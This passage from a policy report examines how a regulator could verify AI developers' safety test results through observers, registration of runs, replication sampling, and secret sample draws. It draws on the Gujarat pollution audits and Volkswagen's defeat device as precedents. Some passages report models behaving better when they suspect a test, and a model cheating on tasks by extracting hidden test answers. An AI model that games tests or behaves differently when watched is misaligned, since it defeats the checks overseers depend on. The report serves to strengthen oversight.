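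The grader, whether a person or another AI model, also needs checking. The observer could slip in replies that independent experts have already marked and see whether the grader gives them the same marks. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends validating AI graders against human experts and documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

Checking a set-up through questions has a modest precedent. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Answers are weaker evidence than an inspection, because a dishonest company can lie. But a company that is asked a specific question has to lie to hide a problem it could otherwise have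 left out, and a regulator can punish a false statement more easily than an omission.

### What to check during the run

An observer has to follow the data as well as watch the experiment. In Daihatsu's 1998 crash test, for example, a tester replaced the official data with data from a rehearsal. In an AI test, the computers could send each request and reply to the regulator's storage as the test proceeds, before anyone at the company can edit them.

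The log should include every run and reply, even runs that crashed or that somebody stopped, with the reason, and replies the applicant wants to exclude. The plan should define in advance what justifies an exclusion, and whoever decides should not know how it would affect the score. If the applicant drops 40 ambiguous requests from the hacking-help test, the regulator should be able to calculate the result with and without them.

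Complete logs are hard to produce even for a company that is trying. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) that it thought might involve internet access. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed some. Staff discovered the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The outside request therefore exposed the gap before METR had read anything. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case as serious. No human observer could read that many transcripts, so a regulator would need software to search the logs and would have to test that software too.

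### Why every run needs to be registered

An observer who attends one run knows nothing about the earlier ones. The applicant could practice the test of whether its model helps with hacking in private, and invite the observer only when it expected to pass.

An applicant can use private rehearsals to find which settings or version of the model score best, then present that combination as its only one. The slightly unsafe model that passes one run in three still has a one-in-three chance in front of the observer, however often it has passed in private, unless the applicant can repeat a lucky run. This may be possible on a tightly controlled system. Software picks a model's words partly at random, using a sequence generated from a starting number called the seed, and on such a system the same seed can produce the same replies. An applicant that tried 20 seeds in private with this model would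 almost certainly find one that passed, so the observer should choose the seed on the day.

The applicant might also abandon an observed run that is going badly. If it can see the running total, it knows at the eleventh helpful reply that the model has failed, and it could blame a network fault and start again. With three attempts, the slightly unsafe model's chance of passing rises to about 70 percent.

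Registration would make these tactics visible. Before each run, the applicant would send the regulator the model's hash, the version of the test, the settings, the grader and the planned number of requests. The regulator would return a numbered, dated receipt. After the run, the applicant would report the result under that number, or explain why there was none. A registered run with no reported result would prompt questions, much as an unfinished study on a toxicology laboratory's master schedule does.

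The regulator could then judge all the runs together. If the slightly unsafe model, whose true rate is 1.2 percent, takes the hacking-help test five times and the applicant submits only the best run, the model has a nearly nine in ten chance of passing. If the regulator instead pools the 5,000 replies and applies the same 1 percent limit, the model is allowed 50 helpful replies but is expected to give about 60, so its chance of passing falls to roughly one in nine. Pooling makes sense only for runs of the same model under the same conditions. If the applicant fixed a real fault between runs, the earlier results are for a different model, though the regulator would still want to know what changed.

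Developers test their models constantly during training, so requiring staff to fill in a form for each test would be unworkable. Instead, the testing software could register runs automatically, and the requirement could cover only experiments in the certification plan and close variants of them. A determined applicant could still evade the requirement by rehearsing on 1,000 similar requests and describing this as ordinary development. Records of computing use might reveal a large hidden test, but the hacking-help test is small enough to go unnoticed among a company's other work. Registration is therefore better at exposing discarded official runs than private rehearsals.

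### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

Outside reviewers have begun to see some of what AI companies leave out of their public reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026 with some passages redacted, assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from the company's models. In the section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk low.

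In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR using Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have reached the same overall rating but trusted the monitoring too much.

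METR had more access for a second review, of the section on AI systems that automate research. Over about 11 weeks, it examined internal data and interviewed employees (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, after seeing non-public material about the company's previous report, METR (2026) had concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

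In each review, METR was less satisfied with the company's argument than the company was. The reviews were not designed to uncover fraud, and none did. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from a document that Anthropic had written, so they could notice weak reasoning and awkward examples but could not discover an experiment that the document left out. Their review is good evidence for letting outsiders read what the public cannot, but we can learn little from it about whether an observer would catch an applicant that was hiding something.

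### Cost, expertise, confidentiality and capture

Observing experiments takes a lot of staff time. If a certification plan contained 200 experiments and each needed two observers for three days, the regulator would spend 1,200 working days on one model, or about a year's work for five or six people. Real plans could need far more. When Anthropic announced that METR researchers would have the same access as employees, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expected the researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

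A regulator could reduce the burden by sending staff only to the experiments most likely to decide approval and monitoring the rest through automatic logs. Observing experiments also costs little compared with building a leading model. The danger is that an understaffed regulator will delegate the work to the applicant to save money, as the FAA did with Boeing. Delegating routine tests may be reasonable, but the regulator should keep responsibility for those that could block approval.

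Expertise is harder to buy. An observer who does not know the latest jailbreaks cannot tell that the applicant is using old ones, and most people who do know them work for AI companies or could earn more there. A regulator could borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits and pair them with experts in the danger being tested. Anthropic similarly recommends that companies designing their own tests have experts in measurement work with experts in the subject. The regulator would still need enough permanent staff to judge what the specialists told it.

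Companies also worry about exposing their secrets, sometimes with good reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that publishing the details would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

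This is an argument against publication, not observation. The regulator can see the evidence in confidence if it keeps that evidence secure, and *Certified Safe* recommends strict security for the regulator's information and staff. The public then has to trust the observer, so it should at least know how much was withheld. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. For the October review, by contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely, though it made no redactions. A certification law should not give applicants that veto.

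Capture happens when an observer comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. It can happen without bribery. BRE wanted to keep its customers, and Boeing's authorised employees depended on Boeing for their careers. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside body working inside the company, and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and needs their permission to do this work.

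The usual remedy is to stop the observer's income from depending on the applicant's satisfaction. Applicants could pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the observers, move them between companies and limit how soon they could take a job with a firm they had observed. The regulator would also need a legal right of entry, so that a critical observer did not risk losing access. Existing arrangements are voluntary, although a draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Government observers could still be captured by the companies they observe. The House committee's staff also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

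## Repeating a sample of the applicant's experiments

A regulator can repeat experiments to check results that the applicant produced without an observer present. This should be easier for AI than for most products, because the regulator can run the same test on an exact copy of the model. The regulator would still have the time and money to repeat only some of the experiments, which make up the replication sample.

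### From locked results to an investigation

The applicant first sends the regulator the score of every experiment in the certification plan, along with the requests, settings, software, replies and marks, and cannot change them afterwards. The regulator draws the sample only after receiving these records, because otherwise a dishonest applicant could run the chosen experiments properly and invent results for the rest. Ideally, the regulator does not tell the applicant which experiments are in the sample.

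Next, the regulator reruns each chosen experiment with the applicant's own set-up. If the applicant reported honestly, the new result should be close to the reported one. The regulator can then change the set-up, for instance by using newer jailbreaks or giving the model more time. It should keep the results of the two reruns separate, because a different result with the applicant's set-up casts doubt on the record, while a different result with a changed set-up may only mean that the original test was weak.

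Changing the set-up can matter a great deal when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its replies into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 agent runs and measured the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0, where a ranking is all noise, to 1, where it would stay the same under new conditions. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves, regardless of scaffold, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

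Adding more tasks does not solve this. Hardy and colleagues show that, with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is M / (M + S/k), where M is the variance in scores due to the models, S is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and k is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal and the testers use one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.5. These figures describe rankings rather than pass marks, but a regulator that reran an agent test with its own scaffold could easily get results that differ from an honest applicant's, and it could not find out why by lengthening the test.

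When its results disagree with the applicant's, the regulator should check its own set-up first, since that is the easiest explanation to rule out. It can then compare the two sets of replies one by one, run the test again and ask the applicant for an explanation. If the disagreement is still unexplained, it can inspect the applicant's computers and interview its staff. If it finds a false result, it should repeat all the same team's other experiments, much as the FDA audited Industrial Bio-Test's other studies.

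### Why the regulator needs full access to the model

A regulator that can only type questions into the public product cannot repeat most safety experiments. The applicant's testers may have switched off a filter, trained the model further or read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends giving the regulator access to everything the developer can use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds a reason specific to AI. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of a model, o3. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A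 tester unable to edit the model's reasoning could not have run or repeated this experiment.

Reading the reasoning is not always enough either. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5 percent of cases where it had not mentioned this, compared with 0.8 percent where it had. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer), versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train it further. It also wants them to have an equivalent of any other access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in wider access because testing models is its business, but a regulator without the access the company's testers had would be running a different experiment.

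The regulator should also run the model on computers it controls. Evaluators usually send their requests over the internet to the developer's machines and have to trust that the right model is answering. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025), which describes a public leaderboard of AI agents, reports that some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged address without notice. If the regulator runs the model from its own copy of the files, it can be sure that the model stays the same throughout the rerun, but it must separately confirm that this is the model the applicant tested.

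### The chance of drawing a false result

Suppose the applicant submits N experiments, m of which are false, and the regulator repeats n of them, chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one false result is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only genuine results.

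If five of the applicant's 100 experiments have false results, a sample of 20 has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the five. To raise the chance to 95 percent, the regulator would have to repeat 45 experiments. If only one result is false, a sample of 20 has a 20 percent chance of including it.

Repeating only a sample of experiments has a serious weakness, which is that an applicant that falsifies a single result, where it matters most, will usually escape detection, though one that falsifies many is fairly likely to have at least one of them selected. Whether a 20 percent risk of being caught would deter an applicant from falsifying a single result depends on the penalty.

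The regulator can also draw a false result and fail to expose it, because an identical rerun will reproduce a pass that came from weak jailbreaks or from training on the test questions. If the regulator has a 50 percent chance of exposing each false result it draws, its chance of exposing at least one of the five falls from 68 to about 41 percent.

| Experiments repeated, out of 100 | Chance of drawing the only false result | Chance of drawing at least one of five | Chance of exposing at least one of five, if each one drawn has a 50% chance of exposure |
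|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 41% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | 72% |

Finding no false experiments in a sample is only weak evidence that the rest are genuine. If the regulator repeats 20 of an applicant's 100 experiments, chosen at random, and all 20 are genuine, it can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 13 of the 100 are false. This assumes that the regulator would recognise any false experiment it repeated.

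### Which experiments to draw

In simple random sampling, every experiment has the same chance of selection. This method is easy to defend because nobody can accuse the regulator of singling out a company's weak spots, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how many results are false. But it can miss whole categories of experiments. If 10 of the 100 experiments test the most dangerous capabilities, a sample of 20 has a nearly 10% chance of including none of them.

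In stratified sampling, the regulator sorts the experiments into groups and draws at random from each, so it can't miss a whole group. For example, it might take 2 of the 10 dangerous-capability tests and 18 of the other 90. It could also group experiments by the team that ran them, which would have made sense at Daihatsu, where a few groups of testers did much of the cheating. Stratifying doesn't raise the chance of selecting a single false result, which is still 20 percent if the regulator takes the same share of each group.

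With risk-weighted sampling, the regulator repeats more of the experiments where a false result would do most harm or where the applicant had most reason to cheat. It could repeat all 10 dangerous-capability tests and 10 of the other 90 experiments. The sample would then include any false result among the dangerous-capability tests, without making the sample larger. But a false result elsewhere would have only an 11 percent chance of selection, and an applicant that could guess the weights would know where to cheat. The regulator should therefore give every experiment some chance of selection. It also has to correct for the weights if it wants to estimate how many results are false overall.

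For AI certification, risk-weighting seems the best of the three because some experiments matter much more than others. Results that barely passed deserve more attention, as do tests that the applicant ran without an observer. *Certified Safe* recommends a representative sample, which suits a regulator that wants to know whether an applicant's work is generally sound. Such a sample is much less suited to finding one false result that decides the application.

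### Telling fraud from chance

Suppose the applicant reports helpful replies to 10 of 1,000 requests on the hacking-help test, or 1 percent, which is the highest rate that passes. The regulator repeats 400 of the requests and also counts 10 helpful replies, or 2.5 percent.

The regulator can use a z-test to check whether chance could explain the gap. It assumes that both sets of replies have the same true rate, p, and estimates p by pooling them, which gives 20 helpful replies in 1,400, or about 1.4 percent. The standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance, is √[p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/400)], or about 0.7 percentage points. The observed gap of 1.5 points is about 2.1 times as large, so z is about 2.1. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this big would arise about 3 times in 100 (p-value about 0.03). An exact test, which is more accurate for such small counts, gives a p-value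 of a little over 0.04.

The result is suspicious by the usual 5 percent standard, but an honest experiment also has a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious. When the regulator repeats 20 honest experiments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. A regulator that treated every alarm as fraud would accuse most honest applicants.

The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The regulator would then need to find 14 helpful replies in 400, instead of 10, to flag a result, so it would not flag this one.

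The correction protects honest applicants but lets more fraud through. If the model's true rate is 2.5 percent and the applicant altered its count to 10, a rerun of 400 requests would have about a 54 percent chance of flagging the result at the 5 percent threshold, but only about 13 percent at the corrected one. If five of the 100 results were false in this way, the chance of flagging at least one of them in a sample of 20 would be about 44 percent at the 5 percent threshold and 12 percent at the corrected one. A regulator that relied only on statistical evidence at the corrected threshold would therefore very likely miss the fraud.

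A better approach is to use the lenient threshold to decide which results to investigate, and to require much stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Twenty honest comparisons would produce one false alarm on average, which is manageable. The regulator might begin by running more requests to check whether its own first rerun was unlucky. But if the applicant's original run was lucky, every rerun would disagree with it even if the applicant was honest. The regulator has to examine the stored replies and logs to tell luck from fraud.

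Reruns of honest experiments will tend to look somewhat worse than the originals, because applicants submit results that passed. When the slightly unsafe model with a true rate of 1.2 percent passes the hacking-help test, it gives about 8 helpful replies on average. A repeat of all 1,000 requests will give about 12. So a small average shift against the applicant is not a sign of fraud.

The regulator also doesn't have to prove fraud to withhold approval. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would have less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of giving 10 or more helpful replies in 400. The rerun is therefore strong evidence that the model fails the requirement, though only weak evidence that the applicant lied. The regulator could reasonably refuse approval until a larger test showed whether the model meets the requirement.

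With a fixed budget, repeating many experiments briefly is usually better than repeating a few thoroughly. Suppose the regulator can collect 8,000 replies and five of the 100 results are false in the way just described. If it runs 400 requests from each of 20 experiments, it has a 44 percent chance of flagging at least one false result. If it instead runs all 1,000 requests from each of eight experiments, it would recognise a false result more reliably but draw fewer of them, and its chance would fall to about 29 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm would also fall, from 64 percent to 34 percent.

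Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reran GPQA, a test of science questions, and compared its results with the scores that AI companies had reported for their own models. It found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. This is reassuring only about tests on which companies want high scores.

### Honest reasons for disagreement

The z-test assumes that both runs used the same model under the same conditions and that their results differed only by chance. In agent tests, even chance alone causes larger differences than many people expect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on 500 programming problems, using two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

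Turning off the deliberate randomness did not help. At a setting called temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely next word, but small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change the choice. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first run then planned to search for a particular piece of code, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second planned to look through the source code more generally, and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that testers typically need nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 runs to detect a difference of 1 point.

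Scores on short tests vary even more. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated one model twice. Most scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score on a benchmark with only 50 tasks changed by about 11.

A model's average score can stay steady while its results on individual test cases vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 test cases, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. If the regulator compares results case by case, it should therefore expect many disagreements even when the applicant is honest. It should be more concerned if the applicant reports that its model failed a dangerous task every time, but the regulator's copy completes it every time.

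Many companies will want to show that a safeguard reduces harm, which requires comparing two scores that both vary between runs. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about videos, runs two systems on the same questions each time and tests whether the gap between their scores changes from one run to the next. A regulator could likewise rerun the hacking-help test with and without a filter and check whether the filter's benefit persists, instead of checking each score separately.

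Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point difference between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups on one agent benchmark. But more computing resources don't always raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues found that making models reason for longer reduced their accuracy in most of the runs they compared. The regulator therefore cannot assume that a low score means the applicant gave the model too little time.

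The tools a model has during a test can greatly affect its score. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had often looked up published solutions to programming problems instead of working them out. When Cursor hid the code's later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If the applicant ran a hacking test without internet access and the regulator ran it with access, their results could differ greatly even if neither had done anything wrong.

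Other differences come from faulty software and incomplete runs. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail without any error message, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. In a certification test, the plan would need a rule for counting missing problems.

The regulator can also misgrade its own rerun, especially if it uses AI agents to save staff time. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave research agents identical financial data several times and asked whether the data contained a real pattern. For three of the models, two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12 to 20 percent of the time. A regulator should not rely on one run of such an agent to decide whether an applicant's results hold up.

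Applicants can prevent many false alarms by submitting the complete set-up, including the exact wording of prompts, the software versions, the time limits and the instructions for graders. The regulator should treat missing details as a fault in the submission, so that an applicant cannot later blame an undisclosed setting when a repeated experiment gives a different result.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

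Two honest testers can disagree even about the same set of results. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it used its trial submissions to uncover information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because few results remained for several of the long tasks.

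METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities were not far beyond its rivals'.

If a certification basis set a limit of 40 hours for a model released without extra safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass or fail depending on how cheating was scored. An applicant that counted cheating as failure would report 11 hours, while a regulator that counted it as success would report more than 270. Rerunning the experiment could not settle the disagreement, because both sides' data would be correct.

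The certification plan should set the scoring rule before the test. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model does honest work. It could be badly misleading in a dangerous-capability test, since someone who wants to break into a computer system does not care whether the model follows the rules. The applicant should also submit full transcripts, so that the regulator can apply a different rule without running the test again.

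METR worked under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, and says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What repetition costs

The computing bill for most reruns would be small. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used a later version of the same data, in which 242 evaluations cost about $46,000. Each evaluation tested one agent on one benchmark and cost about $190 on average. At that price, a regulator could repeat 20 experiments nine times each for about $34,000. Tests with longer tasks or more expensive models could cost many times as much, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

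Paying people is the larger expense. Experts have to mark replies in the hacking-help test, and a red-team exercise depends on their skill and ingenuity. Someone also has to get the applicant's software working on the regulator's computers. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built a common system for running agent tests, which cut the time to hours. A regulator could save a lot of work by requiring all applicants to submit their experiments in one standard format. *Certified Safe* points out that most of the cost of an automated test is in building it. Running it again costs little, which also makes it cheaper to retest a model after the applicant changes it.

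Repeating only some experiments several times reduces the cost further. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tested 32 combinations of agent, method and benchmark, and running them all three times would have cost about $7,500. Instead, it ran 17 of them three times to measure the normal variation and the other 15 once, which reduced the number of runs from 96 to 66. A regulator could similarly repeat a few experiments many times to learn how much each type of score varies, then use those figures to judge single reruns of the others. This would work only if the variation was similar across experiments, which the regulator would have to check.

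### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best evidence that checking a sample can reduce false reporting comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests some auditors did not take them.

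In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The other factories continued under the old system, and the researchers back-checked a sample of them near the end for comparison.

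Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, particles from factory boilers, they put 73 percent of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19 percent of the back-checks fell. They reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit, compared with 59 percent in the back-checks. The pattern revealed widespread fraud but did not prove that any particular reading was false. An AI regulator could look across many experiments and applicants for the same bunching of scores just inside the pass marks.

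The reform made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued, since auditors put 39 percent of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

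Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. According to Duflo and colleagues, this happened because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest factories had the most to lose from accurate reports.

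The experiment did not measure the effect of back-checks alone, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately. The parts also support one another. An auditor who faced no back-checks could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Without random assignment, factories could still choose an auditor known for leniency, even if back-checks sometimes caught it.

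Some evidence hints at the separate effects, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could now happen there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

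Back-checks are very similar to a replication sample. They would work better for AI in one respect, because a regulator can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions could change between the audit and the back-check. But the Gujarat auditors were outsiders who made many reports and could lose future work, while a single result might matter a great deal to an AI applicant testing its own model. The regulator could reduce this difference by requiring applicants to use outside laboratories, which it would assign and pay from a common fund. It would struggle to measure the effect of each change separately, because even Gujarat's 473 factories were too few for that, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

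## Concealing which tests will be checked or run

The auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones. A regulator of AI models could similarly hide which of an applicant's experiments it will repeat. It could also hide the content of further tests that it will run itself. *Certified Safe* suggests both, but the two methods catch different kinds of fraud.

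### Hidden samples and hidden tests

An applicant that learns which 20 of its 100 experiments the regulator will repeat can run those honestly and falsify any of the other 80 without risk. Even if it learns only 10 of the 20, it can put five false results among the other 90 experiments, and the chance that the regulator repeats at least one of them falls from 68 to 45 percent.

An applicant may not need a leak to learn which tests will go unchecked. If a regulator has never repeated a red-team exercise because hiring the experts costs too much, every applicant can infer that the regulator probably won't repeat theirs and that they can cheat on it.

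Hiding the sample does not help when a test is compromised, for instance because the applicant trained its model on the requests. Solving that problem requires new requests. But new requests are a poor check on the applicant's records, because an honest applicant's score would also change somewhat.

A hidden test is much harder to protect than the replication sample. The test has to stay secret for as long as the regulator wants to use it, which could be years, while the sample has to stay secret only until the applicant can no longer change its results.

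### Locking the results before drawing the sample

The easiest way to keep the list of checks secret is to draw it after the results are submitted. Colorado has done this in its elections since 2017. Counties first upload the records from their voting machines. State officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit number, which a computer program uses to pick the paper ballots that the counties must check. Nobody can leak the list before the dice are rolled, and the counties can safely see it afterwards because they have already submitted their records.

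An AI regulator that wanted to keep the list from the applicant a little longer could do it like this:

1. The regulator chooses a long secret number and publishes its hash. This commits the regulator to the number without revealing it.
2. The applicant submits all its results, with the replies, logs, settings and a copy of the model. The regulator returns a dated receipt containing a hash of the whole submission.
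3. At a time agreed in advance, the regulator takes a number from a public source, such as the beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a new random number every minute.
4. A published program combines the secret number with the public one and uses the result to pick the sample.
5. After the reruns, the regulator reveals its secret number, and the applicant runs the program to confirm that it picks the same sample.

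The regulator committed to its secret number before the public number existed, so an official can't steer the draw to single out an honest company. The applicant can't work out the list without the secret number, and a corrupt official has no list to sell before the results are locked. If the regulator gives some experiments a higher chance of selection, it has to fix those weights before the draw too.

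An honest applicant will sometimes find a mistake after the lock. The regulator can accept a dated correction and keep the original beside it, as good laboratory practice requires for raw data.

Locking everything at once conflicts with another recommendation in *Certified Safe*, that applicants submit each result as soon as it is ready so that verification can start early. If the regulator always repeats exactly 20 experiments and announces each choice as it is made, an applicant will know after the twentieth that it can falsify the remaining results without being caught by a rerun. The regulator can avoid this by giving each experiment an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated when its result arrives. The number of reruns will then vary, usually between 12 and 28, but the chance of selecting at least one of five false results is 67 percent, almost the same as before.

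The regulator can tell the applicant which experiments it has drawn once it has everything it needs to repeat them. If it told the applicant earlier, the applicant could tidy the relevant logs or send a doctored copy of the model. An applicant that learned its one false result was in the sample could also withdraw the application and resubmit it, with a four-in-five chance that the new sample would miss that result. The regulator should therefore finish the reruns even if the applicant withdraws. If it needs the applicant's help to get some software working, it can ask for help with more experiments than it plans to repeat, to avoid revealing the sample.

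### Volkswagen's defeat device

Carmakers in the United States need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a new model. In the standard emissions test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds, which the agency publishes. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test, so repeating it exactly would never have caught the company.

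In testimony to Congress, the EPA (2015) described a software "switch" in Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a test on rollers, the car goes through the speeds of a journey while its steering wheel hardly moves. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during tests. The rest of the time it turned them down or off, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 cars with such software, which the law calls a defeat device.

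Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while measuring diesel emissions for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. They put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes in California (Thompson, Carder et al., 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars were Volkswagens, though the report doesn't name them. One exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35, and the other by 5 to 20. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the standard except on hilly roads.

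California's air regulator also ran the standard test on the two Volkswagens in its own laboratory, twice on one and three times on the other. Both passed, with average emissions of about half the limit or less. Even if a regulator had kept perfectly secret which of Volkswagen's experiments it would repeat, and had repeated them on the right cars, it would have confirmed the company's results every time.

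A road test could also miss the excess emissions, depending on the kind of driving it covered. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens emitted about six times the limit on average, but it stayed within the limit under cruise control on flat highway.

After road tests raised suspicions about its diesels, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, only after the EPA and California made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

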